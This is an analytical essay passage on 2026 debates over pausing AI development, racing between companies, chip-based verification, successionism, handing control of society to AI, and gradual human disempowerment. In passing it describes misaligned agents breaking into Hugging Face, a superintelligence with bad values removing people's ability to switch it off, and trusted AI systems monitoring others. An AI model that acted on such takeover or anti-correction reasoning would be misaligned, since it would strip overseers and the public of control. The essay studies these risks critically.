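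Someone who shares Irving's estimate would accept the delay in the top row if it reduced the risk from 50 per cent to 49. But nobody has measured how much risk a year of safety work removes. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and each year's work removes a tenth of what is left, the first year removes 2 percentage points, the tenth 0.77 and the eleventh 0.70. By the top row's standard, people should then wait ten years and accept the remaining risk of about 7 per cent. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the first year removes only half a point, so they shouldn't wait at all. If they count a trillion future people, they should wait 55 years when the risk starts at 20 per cent.

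Bostrom's own models are more elaborate, but the best delay in them is usually less than ten years. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a real AGI, so he favours building one quickly, then pausing briefly before releasing it widely. He doesn't present this as a policy. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military programmes, or let chips pile up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends.

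The short delays depend heavily on Bostrom's decision to count only people who already exist. In 2003 he had argued that very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's new conclusion reckless. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

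That is a good objection to letting a few companies decide, but consent wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. As Bostrom points out, old and sick people have the most to lose by waiting, and a young majority could outvote them.

### Who should build it, and how fast

Another argument for building advanced AI is that careful people should do it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he helped found Anthropic to start a "Race to the Top", in which a company's safety practices attract staff and customers until its competitors copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He admits that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

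By 2026 people who had tried this strategy were attacking it. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). In October Bengio told staff who care most about safety to quit the leading companies, in a post called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

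Amodei (2026) proposed a middle course in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. His plan was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, have democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and try to reach agreement with authoritarian countries.

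Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable for laboratory work, and it resembles Bostrom's advice to pause late. But governments could have used a pause in 2023 to agree on rules and ways to verify them, which they still lacked three years later.

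Altman and Musk welcomed the plan, but Altman and Amodei made clear that they didn't mean stopping. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why AI companies should regulate themselves at all. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and boasting of a $30 trillion market. His point is about who should have the authority to slow AI down, so it would hold even if Amodei were sincere.

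The statement of 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its February decision to drop its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (November 2026). Signatories included the sceptic Pinker and even some people who want AI to develop faster, as The Next Web reported. The charge that Anthropic's actions contradicted its warnings could appeal to people who disagreed about the danger.

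In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve its successors. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day wait, in addition to the six-week delay in training its next model.

These steps are smaller than they sound. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Keeping up the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the 60-to-90-day rule would postpone it by about two months. These figures are very uncertain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants the company to stop, and compares it to a driver in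 thick fog near the Grand Canyon who only slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

### "Someone else will build it"

Vinge argued in 1993 that a ban on advanced AI would only let somebody else build it first. In 2026, people who took the danger seriously used a version of his argument to explain why careful companies should keep developing the technology. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex and its successor, made this argument in "Against SURA" that autumn. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies, employees and countries should stop even if nobody else does.

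According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. Under Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment keep their lead and spend it on safety just before AI becomes truly dangerous. Alexander argues that if they stop now, they lose that chance and less careful companies take the lead. Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that stopping would usually hurt Plan C, and he thinks that people who resign publicly help to bring about a pause.

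Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to an ordinary arms race, in which each side says that powerful AI is dangerous and that, as the good side, it must therefore go faster. He asks people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same, and racing whenever you trust yourself fails this test.

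Alexander replied that he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender just because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy later. Pace thinks the government should arrest both groups.

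The two comparisons differ in whether anyone can stop all sides. Pace's government can arrest both militias, whereas no authority can order Russia and Ukraine to stop. If governments can restrain all the AI companies, it makes little sense to support the nicest one. If they can't, people do face Alexander's choice between greater and lesser evils. But his examples leave out the danger that AI could kill everyone, including its developers, if something goes wrong. Ukraine's weapons don't pose that danger to Ukrainians or anyone else.

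In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked the weakest form of the proposal. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped trying to make its models more capable and moves the staff to alignment and products. If its rivals don't follow, it resumes capabilities work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 5 per cent after a joint pause, 20 per cent if a careful company wins the race and 40 per cent if a careless one does. If the careful company keeps going and a joint pause has a 10 per cent chance, the total risk is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 20, or 18.5 per cent. If the company stops for good, it has to raise the chance of a joint pause to 61 per cent to match that risk. Under Irving's plan, it can resume with a smaller lead. If the smaller lead raises the risk in a race from 20 to 22 per cent, the chance of a joint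 pause has to reach only 21 per cent.

Alexander's argument also depends on how much safer the careful company is. If its victory carried a 35 per cent risk instead of 20, raising the chance of a joint pause to 23 per cent would be enough to justify stopping for good. METR's criticism of Anthropic's safety case makes a large safety advantage harder to assume, though it doesn't establish which of the two risk figures is more accurate.

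Irving expects conditional promises to be difficult, too. A company that promises to pause if others do must judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others have paused, and companies rarely act on such evidence. It may be easier to persuade one company to stop without conditions and see what happens.

### China and the chips

The same argument applies to countries. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause immediately to show China that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate. It would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't be enough.

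A group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley, studied whether such a deal could hold for ten years. Under their proposal, as described in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026), factories would stop making chips that can train advanced models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Over time, these would replace most or all of the old chips. Someone who stole the new chips couldn't use them to train a leading model.

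This addresses verification, which the 2023 letter left out. It also answers Moravec's point that nobody can stop research that needs no special materials, because advanced AI does need them for now. But the group assumes that world leaders would rather pause than race if they could trust one another to pause. Vinge assumed the opposite, that each side would want to get ahead whatever the other did. Better verification solves the problem of trust, but it can't help if leaders want to get ahead anyway.

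### People who reject any slowdown

In September, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The article also reports that some technology leaders resented the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves. Others doubt the danger. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, complained that their critics have no standard argument for them to answer. Their demand for testable claims is fair, though claims about a disaster that would happen only once are hard to test in advance.

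The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by Mechanize, accepts that AI carries some risk but sees no realistic way for it to kill everyone within three years. He also thinks that safety measures are expensive, so only a company with a comfortable lead can adopt them. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This argument against a pause by the leaders alone is much weaker against one that also binds their competitors.

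wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears instead that a pause would never end. AI progress depends on enormous investment, and once investors lost interest it would be very hard to start again. Grace disagrees. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let you put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, she thinks, people are unlikely to forget about it.

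The fear that a pause could end AI development for good also contradicts the older argument that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone does.

The argument that someone else will build it is therefore a serious reason not to stop alone and permanently, but a weaker reason against a temporary pause or one that governments can verify. It does not prove that nobody can stop. The argument that delay would lead to more deaths also remains valid, but it favours haste only if superintelligence would bring enormous medical benefits, waiting would remove little risk and future generations matter little.

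## Handing over control: from Moravec's machine successors to the dispute of November 2026

Most people on both sides of the argument over a pause want humanity to survive AI and stay in charge afterwards. *Successionists*, however, think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. Supporters of *handover* want people to survive but would let AI direct society. These two groups can grant that such AI will exist and work as intended, so their dispute with everyone else is largely about whether these outcomes are desirable.

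### Machines as children

Moravec had tried to estimate when computers would match the brain, and in *Mind Children* (1988) he also described what should happen next. Intelligent machines, which he saw as humanity's offspring, would work for people for a while and then seek their own fortunes, as natural children do, while their parents "silently fade away". This didn't trouble him much, because he thought what matters about a person is the pattern of thought, not the body that carries it.

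Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who had tried to build artificial brains, expected people to fight over this. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he divided them into Cosmists, who want to build godlike "artilects" (artificial intellects), and Terrans, who think that even a small risk of extermination is too much. In his scenario, the Terrans have to attack before the artilects exist, the Cosmists arm themselves in anticipation, and the war kills billions. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists. So far the dispute has mainly involved open letters and resignations, but he was right that people can agree that something is possible and still disagree bitterly about whether to do it.

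The best-known quarrel was between Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, at a party about a decade ago. According to Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Page said that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and called Musk "speciesist" for favouring humans. Ruxandra Teslo says in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that Musk first became interested in AI as a way to fight Page's successionism, but now seems to have made peace with the idea. In 2014 Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but by 2025 he thought this looked increasingly likely.

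Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, gave a more systematic case. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued in four steps that succession is inevitable:

1. Nobody runs the world, and people don't agree on how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

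The first three steps of Sutton's argument resemble Vinge's from 1993. The fourth is doubtful when applied to people, because the cleverest seldom rule, but it is more plausible when applied to species. Even if all four are true, they show only what will happen, not whether people should want it. Sutton added that people can choose how to feel about their successors, and he thought they could be proud of them, as parents are of their children.

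In *The Silicon Man*, published in Arena, Ginevra Lily Davis welcomes Musk's comparison of humanity to a bootloader, a small program that starts a computer and then has nothing left to do. She imagines aliens who arrive in 10,000 years and find a superintelligence where human civilisation used to be, and asks whether human life had a meaning. She thinks it could have, because a thing can have a purpose without a designer. A finch's beak is for cracking nuts, she argues, and humanity may be for building superintelligence. She finds this purpose grand, and also personal because developers train AI on nearly everything people have written, from masterpieces to stray Reddit threads. She adds that the new minds might discover a meaning in the universe that humans cannot understand.

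Davis takes up a problem from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If people learned that aliens had bred them for food, they would know what human life was for, but few would accept that purpose as the meaning of life. She concludes that a purpose must be good as well as real to give life meaning.

The comparison with the beak has another problem. Finches have such beaks because cracking nuts helped earlier finches survive. Earlier humans didn't survive by building superintelligence, so evolution gave humans no such purpose. Davis also points out that superintelligence may be the most important thing people ever make, but that wouldn't make it their purpose, just as dinosaurs didn't exist to make room for large mammals by dying out.

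### What the case for succession assumes

The talk of children and bootloaders rests on roughly this argument. What matters about humanity is its intelligence, knowledge and creativity. Machines will have far more of all three. A future that belongs to machines will therefore contain more of what matters, and people who object are only favouring their own kind.

The argument depends nearly entirely on the first claim but includes no reason to accept it. Yudkowsky similarly inferred greater goodness from greater intelligence in 1996, and later abandoned the inference. A machine could be extremely intelligent and still fill the galaxy with paperclips. And if machines turn out not to be conscious, which Searle's argument leaves open, a galaxy full of them might contain nobody able to enjoy it.

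A successionist can answer that the machines might well be conscious and live wonderful lives. Suppose a machine civilisation would be worth 1,000 times as much as a human one if they did, and nothing if they didn't. Even a 1 per cent chance that they would gives an expected value of 10 human civilisations. But the arithmetic assumes the multiplier of 1,000, which is itself a judgment about value, so it can't support that judgment.

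Even if we accept the multiplier, it doesn't follow that anyone should be replaced. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If machines left people the Sun and used all the others, they would give up a hundred-billionth of what they could have had. The argument therefore supports creating good machine lives but gives almost no support to ending human ones. A successionist also needs a reason why humans and machines can't coexist, such as competition, but such a reason would suggest that succession is likely rather than that it is good.

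The charge of speciesism fails for a similar reason. People who don't want to die for the sake of their successors would object just as much if those successors were cleverer humans. The charge would be fair against somebody who wanted to mistreat conscious machines merely because they were machines. The comparison with children also leaves out that parents usually choose to have children, and that the children don't normally replace everybody else's family.

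Teslo thinks the view is neither common nor popular, although she has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She finds support for handing over control much more common there, and spends most of her essay arguing against it.

### Survival without control

Teslo opens with a remark by someone who builds AI at a large company. He said that once superintelligence exists, he could see no option except permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He didn't prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying. According to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Teslo has estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside AI companies. This is one observer's guess, not a survey result.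 A survey would be hard to design because it would have to distinguish people who want handover from people who, like the man in her story, expect it and would accept it.

Alexander, who also defended careful companies that keep racing to build AI, argued for handover in "Against Against Handover" (October 2026) on the grounds that the state is a provider of services and that people may automate services. If he is right, an AI that runs the courts fairly takes no more from people than one that drives them to work.

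The comparison is persuasive for much of what governments do. Few people feel less free because a computer calculates their tax. But a state also decides which services to provide, who pays for them and what to prohibit. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination and can take a different car next time, but citizens who have handed over the whole state may have no other provider.

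Alexander describes several versions of handover. Teslo thinks Alexander favours the fifth, called "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and tell it to "arrange the world as you see fit". This goes well beyond automating services, because the AI also chooses what kind of world to aim for.

The case for handing over control also depends on people being right about the AI's values. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society is worth 100 if a good AI runs it, 60 if people run it, and 0 if an AI with bad values runs it. A permanent handover is then the better choice if the chance of bad values is below 40 per cent. If people could notice the mistake and take back control half the time, they could accept a chance of up to 57 per cent. Being able to reverse the decision is therefore valuable, but a superintelligence with bad values would have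 strong reason to remove that ability, as the argument over the off switch suggests. Nobody can yet check a model's values well enough to estimate the chance that they are bad. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment even in the far weaker models of July 2026.

Better tests might one day settle that question, but not whether self-government matters for its own sake. Someone who values the AI-run society at only 50, because people don't govern themselves in it, should refuse the handover even if certain the AI is good. Teslo seems to take this position. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would be asked to consent, and she thinks the promised utopia looks closer to a dystopia.

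Handover would end the public's power to dismiss its government. A defender of handover could correctly reply that most individuals would lose very little, because one person's vote almost never decides an election. But voters hold this power together, even though no single voter has it.

Teslo also complains that she has heard no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. This is a serious worry, but it isn't really about handing over control, because the same problem arises under an elected parliament if machines do all the work better than people.

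### "I despise the silent consensus"

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who runs a group at OpenAI that studies the long-term future, attacked handover in a lecture at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that the industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. He called this a "silent consensus" and said that people share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In November he published a version of the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He noted that the views were his own, but they are close to OpenAI's. One of the principles in the company's *Introducing AI Futures* is that human institutions should "retain primacy in the direction of world affairs".

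Ball's evidence against inevitability is that people who believed in it have overestimated the speed of change. If somebody had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the same gap between what AI can do and the effects it has. But Ball conceded that the believers could still be right about the direction of change. If companies run entirely by AI begin to beat those run by people, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go.

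One of his colleagues at OpenAI, who posts under the name roon, thinks that competition is already under way. In a post quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), roon writes that handing over control is easy to oppose in principle, but that the organisations that committed most fully to AI have been the most successful. Roon adds that these organisations end up handing more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original goals.

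Mowshowitz opposes handover too, but thinks most of its other opponents have no plan. He considers every alternative he knows of either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. He accuses AI companies of knowing that the public doesn't want handover, having nothing better to offer, and talking vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will work out the details later, perhaps with the AIs' help.

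The most developed alternative he discusses comes from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. In Barak's plan, people use trusted AI systems to monitor the rest. As long as the trusted systems stay ahead, no misaligned AI becomes strong enough to endanger the world, and people remain in control. Barak thinks this will fail at the current pace of development. The plan needs a limit on how fast AI improves, and he says he doesn't know a good way to set one.

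That makes the plan incomplete, but it doesn't make Mowshowitz's claim true. Limiting the pace requires less of governments than banning superintelligence, and if they can't verify that everyone complies with a limit, they probably can't verify compliance with a ban either. His argument is stronger against people who reject both. They would have to explain how humans could supervise minds that think much faster and better than they do, while rivals gain an advantage by supervising less.

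### Losing control without deciding to

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over, whereas everyone in this dispute speaks as if somebody will make that decision. The loss could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Christiano had also described a gradual loss of control, but in his version the AIs pursue goals that people didn't intend.

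Their argument starts from why economies and states now serve people reasonably well. People vote, strike and choose what to buy. More importantly, economies and states need people's work. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and because she earns money from her own job. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A government that starved its population would soon have no soldiers or tax revenue.

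If AI does the work, governments and companies lose one reason to look after people, which is that they need their labor. A state funded by taxes from AI companies needs its citizens much less, so it has less reason to listen to them. Firms that insist on human supervision lose to firms that don't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines harder to do without. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money influencing laws and public opinion.

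Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay comfortable but direct less and less of what happens. The second would be easy to miss. Suppose AI systems direct 1 per cent of all spending, and this part of the economy grows by 20 per cent a year while the part people direct grows by 2 per cent. After 28 years the two parts are equal. After 50 years people direct less than 3 per cent of the economy, although they have become richer every year and are 2.7 times as rich as at the start.

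These growth rates are invented, and the example assumes that AI systems would own or control wealth. They own nothing today. If people own the AI companies, the profits are human income, however few people receive it. That would be a severe concentration of wealth, which is a different problem from rule by machines. It would lead to rule by machines only if the owners let AI decide how to use the money, or if the law allowed AI systems to own themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push owners toward handing over these decisions, because people will be too slow to supervise what their systems do.

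Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial test of what happens when a state doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Many are dictatorships, which fits the argument, but Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil, has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. If that is why it stayed democratic, strong institutions built before AI replaces most work might survive afterwards. But a state with good enough AI might not need its people even as soldiers, police and officials, as oil states still do.

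*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to scenarios of this kind by examining their mechanisms, and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has not been interrupted yet, and an interruption would not necessarily prevent a handover of control, since companies could keep handing more work to the models they already had for decades.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a related fear, that within five to 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science, even though nobody has attacked them (quoted in Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). People who can't follow a decision can still formally approve it, so a country could keep its elections while its voters lose most of their control over government.

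Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this. Their argument is hard to test because the early stages of the process they describe would look like ordinary economic growth. It does suggest things to measure, such as the share of income that goes to workers and the share of decisions that nobody reviews. Mowshowitz writes that the nonprofit Apollo Research wants a similar measure for AI companies, with governments receiving reports on how much of its own work each company has automated.

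### The quarrel of November 2026

In late November the heads of AI companies began to argue publicly about handover. On 22 November, two days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had already said that month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026), Altman said curing cancer in exchange for all human control would be "a terrible sales pitch". Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic.

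Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 25 November, that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside the company, that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. She named none of these employees. The headline referred to "surrendering human free will", which went well beyond what her sources had described.

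Mills also collected Amodei's own statements. In February, Amodei told the *New York Times* that in "life-critical" cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and order humans around. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An old Anthropic slide that came to light in a lawsuit described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to 2023 and doubts that the company ever fully approved it.

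The passage closest to a handover of control is in Amodei's own 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace". He suggested, without recommending it, that in one possible future economy AI systems would distribute resources to people according to what the systems thought "makes sense to reward in humans", a judgment that could be "derived from human values". Machines would then decide who gets what, which is among the main things people elect governments to decide. Deriving the judgment from human values doesn't remove the difficulty, because people's values change and somebody has to be able to update the machines.

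An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In a long reply the same day, Amodei wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. Castro reports that he compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient, and said AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. Axios said it stood by its reporting and had covered Anthropic's response at length.

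Both accounts could be accurate, since Amodei was describing his own opinion and the spokesperson was describing Amodei's record and the company's training. The report's main claim was about what other employees think, and neither statement shows that. Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, disavowed handover, but his is also only one person's view.

Amodei mainly argued that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. On this reading, his remark about life-critical cases was about tasks. The distinction is sound, and Mowshowitz, who is usually hard on the company, found the denial consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public.

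But the distinction gets weaker as the tasks get larger. Setting interest rates is a task, and so is drafting a national budget. A government could automate one such task after another, each for good reasons, and end up with ministers who sign decisions they can't understand. Kulveit and colleagues expect control to erode this way. A better test than the size of the task may be whether people still set the goal, can understand the result well enough to reject it, and could take the work back. Amodei did name one task, building the next generation of AI, that may need limits however well AI performs it.

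Not everyone believed Amodei. BNN Bloomberg pointed out that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Williams thinks that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, mainly disputes Amodei's right to decide, rather than what he wants. He argues that a democratic process would start with whether to build a machine designed to replace human labour, and that nobody has voted on that. He notes that when CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would give his company up to governments, Amodei said he didn't know about handing it over, but favoured "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments, which would take years to arrange.

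Lovely's objection applies equally to Altman and Wang, who are building the same kind of machine while promising that people will stay in charge of it. They also had a commercial reason to contrast themselves with the leading company. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing over control would feed a backlash against the whole industry. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, had just said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

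Public opinion probably favours Moore. Williams writes that handover is extremely unpopular outside a few circles around San Francisco. The polls Castro cites are less direct. In one, 57 per cent of Americans opposed a new data centre in their community, but people can object to higher electricity bills without having a view on who should govern. Answers about handover would also depend on whether a pollster described an AI god or a reliable service that people could cancel.

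The argument for succession fails because it assumes that intelligence is what matters and gives no reason why people must disappear for machines to flourish. The case for handover is undecided because it depends partly on a test of machine values that doesn't exist yet and partly on how much people care about governing themselves, which no test can determine. Gradual disempowerment remains possible, which makes the executives' promises harder to judge. They all reject a handover and promise to prevent anyone from choosing one, but people could lose control without anyone making that choice.
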